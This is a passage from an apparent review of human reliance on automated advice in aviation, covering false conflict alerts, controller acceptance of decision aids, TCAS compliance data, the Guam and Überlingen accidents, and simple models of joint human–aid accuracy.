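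The same experiment measures mistrust unusually clearly. In the groups with the most accurate cues, a student who ignored the pictures and followed every cue would have been right about 92% of the time. Students who had both the cue and the picture scored the equivalent of about 85% in their first session with cues and 88% in their second, assuming they favoured neither answer. They did much better than without cues, but lost part of the benefit by overruling cues that were more accurate than their own judgement.

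False alarms don't always harm a person's other work. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for traffic conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less and their tracking improved. Perhaps Dixon's students lost time because they kept checking the gauge, while these student pilots paid less attention to the alerts and had more time for tracking. If so, better tracking could hide a growing risk of missing a real conflict.

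### The search for a "cry wolf" effect

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined whether frequent false alarms lead controllers to ignore true ones. They used recorded data on 495 conflict alerts at US control centres, and identified whether each alert was true or false and how the controller had responded. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

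If controllers had learned to ignore the system, those at centres with more false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later. They did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts, or that responses were slower. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the same research, also reports that losses of separation were not associated with the false alert rate across the five facilities. Many controllers had changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

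Controllers at centres with fewer true alerts responded to fewer alerts overall, which fits the pattern that Bliss found. But there was no sign that they ignored alerts at random, as someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones would have to. Controllers can usually judge an alert using their radar display and their plan for the traffic. Most of the laboratory participants had much less evidence to use, or had to read an awkward gauge while doing something else.

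The field study is therefore good evidence against a large "cry wolf" effect in this setting, but weaker evidence that there is no effect at all. It compared only five facilities, which may also differ in traffic, staffing and airspace. When controllers act before an alert, the record cannot show how they would have responded to it if they had overlooked the conflict.

When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers were less likely to act on an alert and more likely to assume that no alert meant no conflict. Controllers most need help with these conflicts. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change, but that designers might modify it to handle such conflicts.

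### False alerts and unnecessary ones

A true alert can be unnecessary if the controller already knows about the danger. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude alerts from 22 US facilities, along with voice recordings of the controllers. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get too close. When controllers did act on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

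From these figures, the researchers estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. This is much higher than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues classed as false, largely because it includes alerts about real conflicts that a controller was already resolving. It also includes alerts raised too early. For example, two aircraft may be heading towards the same point, but one is due to turn away in 12 seconds. The software does not account for the turn, so it raises an alert even though the controller can see there is no danger.

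Unnecessary alerts may damage trust less than false ones. When an alert sounds for a conflict just after the controller has told an aircraft to turn to avoid it, the controller sees that the software can detect real conflicts. An alert for an aircraft that does not exist shows the controller that the software can be badly wrong. Many false alerts fall between these cases, because the controller can see why the software raised them and predict when it will do so again. This may be one reason the US field data showed no "cry wolf" effect, even though controllers did not need so many of the alerts.

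Alerts of either kind still interrupt controllers, who must look to see what the alert concerns and then return to the earlier task. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make reducing such alerts a top priority. Interruptions and added workload are reasons to reduce unnecessary alerts even if controllers still respond promptly to the ones that matter, so this recommendation need not conflict with the conclusion that the software needs no substantial change.

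Nearly all the alerts from one system in West Africa were false in the stronger sense. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 of its short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, about one a day. Experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged only two valid, a false alert rate of 99.4%. In 258 cases there were not two aircraft, mostly because the software had failed to combine two sources of position data and treated one aircraft as two.

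In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said that they examined these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they simply inhibited them. The controllers had good reason to doubt the alerts, since 313 out of 315 were false. None of the false alerts coincided with an incident, and the controllers had other, more reliable tools that warned of conflicts earlier. Whether inhibiting the alerts was also sensible depends on whether a controller can recognise a phantom aircraft at a glance. If so, checking an alert takes almost no time and would preserve the benefit of the rare valid one. Repairing the software would be a better remedy than training, because training cannot make such unreliable alerts worth much of a controller's attention.

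### Rejecting advice for reasons other than error

People also reject recommendations from systems that have made no mistakes. In the study by Sadler and colleagues, 12 airline pilots acted as ground staff and used a NASA planning tool to choose diversion airports for six aircraft at a time. The tool always recommended the airport it calculated to have the lowest risk. For half of the aircraft, even the best airport had only a 40% to 65% chance of a landing on the first attempt.

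The pilots followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition. They looked into other airports more than three-quarters of the time when the tool displayed a high risk, and less than 40% of the time when it displayed a low one. They also seem to have rejected more of the high-risk recommendations. One passage of the paper reports the opposite, but the number of pilots who followed every recommendation supports this reading. The pilots appear to have believed the tool's estimate of the danger, but not that every other airport was worse, as its recommendation implied.

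Each of these rejections was a mistake by the tool's calculation. But pilots said in interviews that in an emergency they also consider whether an airport has services and facilities for their airline, which was not one of the tool's main factors. Someone who rejects a recommendation because the system left out something important may be right, but an experimenter who scores the answer against the system's own standard will count the rejection as disuse.

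Controllers may turn down a workable solution because they would have solved the problem differently. Conformance is the match between a system's proposed solution and the one the person would have chosen. The MUFASA project tested how much conformance matters. Controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand, and the researchers recorded their solutions. In a later simulation, a decision aid gave each controller suggestions that they were led to believe came from software. Half were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were adequate but different solutions from other controllers.

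In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), 16 professional controllers accepted suggestions more often when they matched the controllers' own solutions. They also agreed with those suggestions more and responded to them faster. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) found a similar difference in acceptance among nine trainees, but it was not statistically significant, as one might expect with so few people.

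More surprisingly, controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project. The replays were solutions that the controllers themselves had chosen for the same conflicts.

Controllers may reject correct advice because they are biased against advice from a machine, because they would not always choose the same solution again, or because the display presents the solution in a way they find hard to accept. Westin, Borst and Hilburn set out to examine these three factors separately with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

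Inconsistency alone could produce the observed rejection rate of 23.8%. Consider a hypothetical controller who has two equally good ways to solve a conflict and picks the favourite 86% of the time. The recorded solution will differ from the one the controller prefers today in about 24% of cases (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A controller who rejects every suggestion that differs from today's preference will therefore reject about 24% of them, without any mistrust of automation. The example is too strict, since the real controllers also accepted suggestions that differed from their own solutions, but it shows why the observed rate does not measure bias. A fairer test would present the same solution to some controllers as a colleague's and to others as the computer's.

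If conformance increases acceptance, designers could adapt a tool to each controller. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explored this approach. With such a tool, controllers might reject fewer good suggestions, and would find its plans easier to follow and monitor. But a tool that copies a controller's habits will copy the bad ones too, and a wrong suggestion that looks familiar may be harder to reject. Such a tool also helps least when the controller has misunderstood the traffic, because the most useful suggestion would then be one the controller would not have thought of. The MUFASA experiments used only workable solutions, so they measured acceptance but did not test whether conformance helps controllers tell good advice from bad.

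### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit high ground about three miles from the airport at Guam while approaching to land at night. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. In its 2000 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board said the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It named his fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors.

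The Board also named the FAA's decision to inhibit Guam's minimum safe altitude warning system because of nuisance alerts. The system uses radar data to warn controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It covered a radius of 55 nautical miles but was inhibited within 54, so it worked only in a ring one mile wide. Without the inhibition, it would have produced an alert about a minute before the crash. A controller would still have had to notice the alert and get a message to the crew, so the alert might not have saved the flight.

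The case fits the usual account of disuse caused by unwanted alarms much better than it fits an account based on an individual's mistrust. The system gave the controllers on duty that night no warning to reject. The organisation had made the decision long before, for every flight and every controller, so a questionnaire about the controllers' trust would not have detected it.

The FAA may have been right to doubt the alerts, but the evidence did not justify having almost none. Allendoerfer and colleagues later estimated that between 87% and 97% of the low-altitude alerts at the US facilities they studied were unnecessary, so doubt about any single alert was probably warranted. But a system that gives one useful alert in 30 may still be valuable if that alert prevents an aircraft from hitting a hill. Inhibiting the system at Guam also meant that nobody there could see which alerts it would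 have given, and that evidence could have changed the decision.

The aircraft's own ground proximity system did warn the crew. In the last ten seconds it called out "sink rate", meaning that the aircraft was descending too fast, and the first officer replied that the sink rate was okay. This looks more like mistrust, but he may have thought that the descent rate was acceptable for a landing, and the call did not indicate that there was a hill ahead.

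People have silenced low-altitude alerts outside Guam too. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation which found that someone at a US facility had muffled the alert speaker with paper and masking tape. The researchers recommended a function like a snooze button, which would let a controller silence an unnecessary alert but would bring it back automatically if the situation met further criteria, such as the aircraft continuing to descend.

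## Inconsistent reliance: use that does not track the quality of advice

Reliance is inconsistent when, for example, a controller accepts a poor suggestion in the morning and rejects a sound one in the afternoon. Such a controller is neither trusting nor mistrustful overall, and the day's acceptance rate may look normal. Inconsistent reliance takes three forms. Different people may treat the same advice differently, one person may change over time, and the same person may use a system differently when the task or workload changes.

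Any of these variations can be sensible. Two controllers may reasonably rely on a tool to different degrees if one is better at the task or knows something the other does not. The difference is unjustified if one of them saw the tool fail in its first week, stopped using it, and never found out that it usually works. A pilot should rely more on a diversion assistant after an update has corrected its fuel estimates, but a single bad proposal is a poor reason to reject the next one if the pilot already knew that one in ten is bad. Some of the controllers in the MUFASA project who turned down their own earlier solutions may have preferred a different one that day.

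Workload affects how well a person performs without help, so it can change whether advice is worth following. In a hypothetical example, a conflict-resolution tool suggests a good solution 80% of the time. A controller working alone finds a good solution 90% of the time in light traffic and 70% of the time in heavy traffic, and conflicts are split evenly between the two conditions.

| What the controller does | Good solutions in light traffic | Good solutions in heavy traffic | Average |
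| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the tool | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Never follows the tool | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Follows it only in heavy traffic | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Follows it only in light traffic | 80% | 70% | 75% |

The controller who follows the tool only in heavy traffic gets the best results but looks erratic because the tool is equally good all day. A controller who follows it only in light traffic uses it just as often and gets the worst results. To tell justified selective use from inconsistent reliance, a researcher has to know how good the advice was and how well the person would have done without it.

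### Seventeen army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested what makes professional aviators use automation. Seventeen active-duty army aviators, with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours, each completed four trials of about five minutes on the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery.

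Automation was available for all four of the battery's tasks. Delegation meant switching it on without a prompt, and compliance meant switching it on in response to a prompt that appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. They rated their workload during the trials, and after each trial they completed a 12-item checklist rating their trust in the system they had just used.

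The automation's reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used it. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave the system higher trust ratings afterwards, but neither that tendency nor the ratings predicted how often they delegated, whether they complied with prompts, or how long they left the automation on.

The task mattered much more. The researchers counted whether each aviator delegated each task in each trial, which gives 68 opportunities per task.

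| Task | Trials in which the aviator delegated it |
| --- | --- |
| Fuel management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Radio messages | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Gauge monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Fuel management and tracking need continual attention, so delegating them frees more of it. Compliance with prompts did not vary by task, but it rose with workload. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. Delegation was more strongly associated with leaving the automation on for longer than compliance was.

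Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a score 1.06 points higher, but the aviators who used it more did not report less workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that these aviators kept monitoring the automation, so the task felt no easier. This explanation is plausible and could be tested with the eye movements that the researchers recorded but left out of the analysis.

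Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of reliability were good enough to be useful, in which case the result on reliability does not show that the aviators ignored the quality of the automation. If an aviator handling four tasks would have managed only 60% on one of them by hand, handing it over was right whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable. If the aviator would have managed 80%, handing it over was right only at 90%. The report does not give manual performance for each task under the same conditions, so we cannot tell which was the case.

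The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. The researchers set the two levels by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which is harder to spot than an outright mistake. Even if every result were plainly right or wrong, a person who saw ten results from each system would see the 70% system do at least as well as the 90% system about 19% of the time. Comparing the trust ratings at the two levels would help to show whether the aviators noticed, but the report does not include that comparison.

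The higher scores are also hard to interpret, because the aviators chose when to use the automation. An aviator may leave it on because a trial is going well, which would make automation look more helpful than it is. The prompts could have the opposite effect, since they appeared only when performance was already poor. An experiment that assigned people to different amounts of automation would avoid both problems.

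The small sample matters most for the findings of no effect. In a simple correlation across 17 people, the coefficient has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The study used a more elaborate analysis with repeated trials, but 17 aviators are still too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use. Five minutes is also a short time to learn how a system behaves. If aviators flew with it for months, their use might come to match its reliability, or their trust in it.

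### What a trust questionnaire misses

The army result fits earlier findings by Lee and Moray and by Drnec and colleagues that trust was only one of several influences on use. People usually answer questionnaires about a system in general, after the event, whereas a pilot who receives a recommendation has to decide about one case in the moment, with some alternative available. A controller who trusts a conflict tool highly may still reject its suggestion because the aircraft has already begun to turn, and one who distrusts the tool may accept its suggestion because there is no time to work out a better one. In both cases, accurate questionnaire answers would predict the wrong behaviour.

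Even if trust predicted use perfectly, a trust score would not show whether the use was appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice that tried to measure appropriate use directly. It points out that people may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. Such agreement does not show what they would do when the system was wrong.

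Researchers can measure behaviour in several ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it cannot show alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | How often the final decision matches the advice | Whether the advice was right, or had any influence |
| Switching after disagreement | How often a person abandons a first decision and adopts the advice | Whether the change was an improvement |
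| Response time | How long a person takes to act on advice | Whether they were checking it, doubting it or doing something else |
| Overrides | How often a person takes control back from the system | Which failures they never noticed |

Suppose two controllers each judge whether 100 possible conflicts are real, seeing a tool's answer after each judgement. Each controller disagrees with the tool in 20 cases, and the tool is right in ten of them. Each then switches to the tool's answer in ten of the 20, so both have a final agreement rate of 90% and a rate of switching after disagreement of 50%. But the first controller switches in nine of the cases where the tool is right and one where it is wrong, while the second switches in five of each. At least when they disagree with the tool, the first controller has good discrimination and the second has none.

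A researcher must split the disagreements by who was right to tell the two controllers apart. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that do this, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. The first controller scores 90% on both measures and the second scores 50% on both. Someone who always switched would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

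These measures leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because that agreement may be coincidence. But this also excludes cases in which both were wrong, which can be the most dangerous. An older method counts how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, whatever they thought beforehand. It covers every case but cannot separate the influence of the advice from coincidental agreement. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the older method and ten used the newer one, so the experiments' results are hard to compare.

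To measure whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person first decided. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a decision before seeing the advice, at least in part of the study. This is practical when a crew is choosing a diversion airport, though deciding first may make them think harder than they otherwise would. A crew responding to a collision warning has no time to record an opinion before acting. The participants in 20 of the experiments were also lay people. For working pilots, researchers mostly have to infer reliance from how the aircraft moved.

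Response times and overrides are easier to record in operation, but they too need a standard for comparison. The delay that false alarms caused in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues was a drawback, but the students could have used it to check the gauge. Similarly, a crew may never override its autopilot because the autopilot is excellent or because the crew is not watching it.

### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance advice

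Collision avoidance is a good place to look for inconsistent reliance in real flight because the advice is specific and radar can record both the advisory and the aircraft's response. The rules also leave pilots little discretion, so one might expect nearly all of them to respond the same way.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data from the busy core of European airspace for EUROCONTROL. They looked at 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since a shorter one may end before a pilot can respond. They could not assess compliance with 144 of these because the data did not include the vertical speeds that the advisories prohibited.

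They scored the rest in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory called for. The adjusted method accounted for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory began, and allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and a normal rate of acceleration after that.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Adjusted method |
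| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| In the right direction but too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the difference in opposite responses, 34% against 1%, comes from advisories to level off, which made up about two-thirds of all advisories. An aircraft may be climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when it gets one. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute when the eight seconds are up. The pilot has responded as the designers of TCAS II assumed, but the strict method can count the continuing climb as an opposite response. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method probably overcounts opposite responses, and that data from the aircraft themselves would show whether it does.

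The two methods give similar estimates of how many pilots had followed the advisory by 12 seconds, 55% and 54%. So we can be fairly confident that many pilots do not respond as required, but not that a third fly the wrong way.

Pilots did worse with advisories to climb or descend, following them not much more than a third of the time by either method. By the adjusted method, about 30% of pilots were following a climb advisory after eight seconds, 41% were responding too weakly and 24% were not responding. Pilots were more likely to follow an advisory that matched what the aircraft was already doing. They followed 40% of climb advisories when already climbing, but 25% when descending.

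In the European data, poor responses to advisories were also frequent at high altitude. The data therefore do not support, as a general account, the common explanation that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews, but the study did not investigate why crews failed to comply.

Radar also cannot show why a crew has switched the advice off. In a two-week sample, about 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no manoeuvres. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake rather than to avoid the advice.

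American data cover far more encounters. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used radar recordings of 80,955 encounters around large US airports between 2008 and 2016. They considered only cases where the first advisory was to climb or descend, and counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet a minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. Their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has worked on TCAS since the 1970s.

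By this standard, which is much looser than the European one, pilots responded to 56% of the advisories. TCAS II specifies a rate of 1,500 feet a minute, so levelling out and then climbing at 600 would count as a response in the American study but as too weak a response in the European one. The higher American figure is therefore not evidence that American pilots comply better.

Londner and Moss found that two circumstances best predicted whether pilots responded to an advisory: whether it told them to reverse their current climb or descent, and whether the two aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Pilots responded to 29% of advisories that required a reversal, which implies a rate of about 71% for the others. When an advisory required a reversal during a parallel approach, only 7% of pilots responded.

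Some of this selectivity is reasonable. US crews may decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay safely clear of it. On a parallel approach, crews can often see the other aircraft, the two are supposed to be close together, and a climb would mean abandoning the landing. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically. In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson attribute some advisories that crews see as unnecessary to a mismatch between the system's alerting criteria and normal, safe separation.

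But parallel approaches do not account for all of the difference. Away from them, pilots responded to 47% of advisories that required a reversal, compared with about 68% of those that did not. An advisory can be correct even if it contradicts the current flight path. If two aircraft are converging because one is descending, the manoeuvre that separates them may well be a climb.

Londner and Moss tested how this pattern would affect safety by simulating nearly four million dangerous encounters. In one version, pilots responded to 66% of initial climb and descend advisories, whatever the situation. In another, the average was the same but the chance of a response varied with the circumstances, as it had in the radar data. The estimated risk of a near collision was higher in the second version, because simulated pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have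 helped most.

This is close to a direct demonstration of inconsistent reliance, because pilots failed to respond to advisories they should have followed. The evidence is limited because the response rates came from real encounters that were mostly safe. Pilots who ignored an advisory when they could see the other aircraft 500 feet below might well have obeyed it in cloud on a collision course. Dangerous encounters are too rare for the radar data to show whether they would.

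### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

In a coordinated encounter, TCAS II advises two crews, and each crew's safety depends on what the other does. Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

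A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The FAA's review of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, describes him working alone at night and moving between two screens about ten feet apart because a late flight was arriving at a nearby airport. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on his display. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to call him but could not get through.

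| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | A pilot on the Tupolev orders the descent |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
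| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory and began to descend, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU. The Tupolev's crew noticed that their advisory contradicted the controller. In the report's cockpit transcript, one pilot says "It says 'climb'" and another replies that the controller is guiding them down. The crew had already begun to descend, so the advisory required them to reverse direction, and American pilots later proved least likely to follow advisories of this kind.

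The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was approaching from the left. The crew had about half a minute to decide whether to trust the automated instruction to climb or the controller, who had told them twice to descend quickly and whose description of the traffic did not match their display.

The crew's manual supported their choice, so it was not necessarily a sign of mistrust in the system. The manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow advisories that contradicted the controller. The Boeing operator's manual, based on FAA guidance, clearly told crews to follow the advisory. According to the FAA, the investigators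 concluded that each crew had followed its own training.

So each crew was following a rule, but the rules were inconsistent with each other. More trust in TCAS might have changed what the Tupolev's crew did, but nobody could have found the problem by studying either crew alone.

Arithmetic shows why one crew's compliance was not enough. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height and have 20 seconds to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. Ignoring reaction times, each can move 500 feet. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one obeys its advisory and the other stays level, they pass 500 feet apart. But if one obeys its advisory to descend and the other descends too, they are still at the same height when they meet. Near Überlingen, both aircraft descended 1,110 feet in the 36 seconds after the advisories.

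The Boeing's advisory was sound when it was issued, on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. Once the Tupolev descended, the advisory was directing the Boeing towards it. The quality of the advice depended partly on whether the Tupolev's crew followed their own advisory, which the Boeing's crew could not control and had little time to find out.

Most real encounters depend less on both crews responding correctly, because only one crew gets an advisory. When both crews get one and one pilot responds weakly or not at all, the other crew's manoeuvre still has some effect. But a pilot who manoeuvres in the opposite direction to their advisory can cancel that effect.

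#### Changes to the rules and the software

The German investigators recommended that pilots everywhere follow the advisory. Japan had asked for the same rule in July 2002, in its report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft. According to *Überlingen*, an article on MiGFlug's company blog, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, amended its regulations in November 2003 so that an advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

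The new rule removed the contradiction the Tupolev's crew had faced, but pilots' responses still vary. Both sets of radar data come from well after 2003, and EUROCONTROL still counted failures to follow advisories among its top five operational risks when Michalski and Drozdowski wrote.

The software changed too, with Version 7.1 of TCAS II revising the logic that decides when to reverse advice during an encounter. A reversal might tell a descending crew to climb because the other aircraft is also descending. Near Überlingen, TCAS II only strengthened its original advice to both crews. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* used more than eight million simulated encounters to study how the new logic performed, particularly when one pilot ignored the advisory.

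Version 7.1 also replaced an instruction that some pilots had misunderstood. The earlier instruction, "adjust vertical speed", did not specify a direction, and some crews did the opposite of what was intended. More trust in the system would not have helped a pilot who misheard or misread the instruction. The new instruction is to level off, which another report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes as a way to reduce opposite responses.

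When one crew disobeys its advisory, reversing the advice to the other crew protects them only if they follow the new advisory as well. To do that, they have to undo a manoeuvre that they began seconds earlier on the same system's advice. Michalski and Drozdowski found only 29 cases in which TCAS strengthened or reversed an earlier advisory and the new one lasted at least eight seconds. By the strict method, pilots followed nine correctly. Five of the 29 were true reversals, and pilots followed two of those.

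## What reliance does to joint performance

A controller's habits of checking, following and rejecting advice affect the final decisions. Joint performance is how well a person and a system do together. When there are only two options, such as "conflict" or "no conflict" between two aircraft, three numbers determine joint performance.

### Accuracy with two options

Let r be the chance that a tool's advice is right, A the rate at which the controller accepts right advice, and B the rate at which the controller accepts wrong advice. The controller ends up with the right answer by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. So

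joint accuracy = rA + (1 − r)(1 − B).

| Controller | Tool is right | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accepts overall | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective | 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Obedient | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Selective | 99% | 95% | 40% | 94.5% | 94.65% |
| Obedient | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

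With the 90% tool, the selective and indiscriminate controllers accept almost the same share of advice, but their accuracy differs by nearly ten points, entirely because the selective controller is better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The indiscriminate controller would be more accurate if they accepted all of the advice.

A controller who selectively rejects a tool's advice does better than one who always follows it when the tool is right 90% of the time, but worse when it is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 pieces of advice, the 90% tool is right 900 times and wrong 100 times. The selective controller rejects 45 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, a net gain of 15. The 99% tool gives only ten wrong answers, and the controller catches six of them but rejects about 50 right ones, a net loss of about 44. The controller rejects the same proportions of right and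 wrong advice in both cases, but the more accurate tool gives far fewer wrong answers to catch and slightly more right ones to reject by mistake.

Overriding improves accuracy only if (1 − r)(1 − B) is greater than r(1 − A). For this controller, the two are equal when the tool is right about 92.3% of the time. With the 99% tool, a controller who still catches six wrong answers in ten would do better than one who always accepts its advice only by rejecting fewer than about six of every 1,000 right answers. Overriding a very reliable system therefore requires much better grounds than overriding a mediocre one, and a habit of overriding learned on an old tool may reduce accuracy after an upgrade.

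### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all mistakes equally. With the 99% tool, the selective controller rejects about eight pieces of right advice for every wrong one caught. That is still worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The harm ratio could easily be higher than eight, because a controller who rejects a sound turn usually loses some time finding another, whereas a bad turn may bring two aircraft too close. A pilot who rejects a sound collision-avoidance advisory may cause a collision, so the two mistakes are closer to equally bad and the rule to obey the advisory makes more sense.

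Many aviation tasks also have more than two options. If a controller rejects a workable turn and chooses a different one, that may work too. Suppose the selective controller finds a workable solution 90% of the time after rejecting the tool's. With the 99% tool, the controller then ends up with a workable solution 99.05% of the time:

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.90 × (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.60) = 0.9905.

That is slightly better than always accepting, so the controllers in the MUFASA project who rejected nearly a quarter of their own earlier solutions may have lost very little by doing so.

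A and B also depend on whether the person and the tool make the same mistakes. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and a controller working alone is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1.5% of cases, so a controller who always knew when to follow the tool would be right 98.5% of the time. If both depend on the same faulty radar data and are wrong together in 8% of cases, that figure falls to 92%.

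Even if the controller's and the tool's errors are independent, having two opinions doesn't help much by itself. The two would disagree in 22% of cases, and the tool would be right in about 61% of those. A controller with no other information should therefore side with the tool every time, which gives 90% accuracy, the same as the tool alone. To do better, the controller needs some sign of which is right in a given case, such as knowing that the tool is less accurate for climbing aircraft.

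### People who do worse than their aids

In experiments, people with a very reliable aid usually do better than they would alone but worse than if they had followed it every time, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. People rely on an aid less as its reliability falls, but may still rely on it too much. Below about 75% reliability, some keep using advice they would do better to ignore.

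*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* measured how much performance people lose by using an aid inefficiently. Participants had to decide whether a signal was present, and an aid gave its own judgement and how certain it was. If it favoured neither answer, an aid this sensitive would be right about 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with mathematical models that combine two judgements, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. People working with the aid came close to the least efficient models, while pairs of people working together did much better. Participants mostly gave the aid too little weight, even though its certainty estimates should have helped them decide when to defer to it.

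Rieger and Manzey found that an aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

These results support handing the decision to the aid only in tasks like the ones tested, where the person has no information that the aid lacks. But a crew choosing a diversion airport may know about a sick passenger the assistant has no record of.

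### The 70% threshold

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be about 70% reliable to help at all. That figure has become a common rule of thumb. *Separation Management*, a technical note for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), explains where the figure came from.

Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored most comparisons as 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if it made it significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

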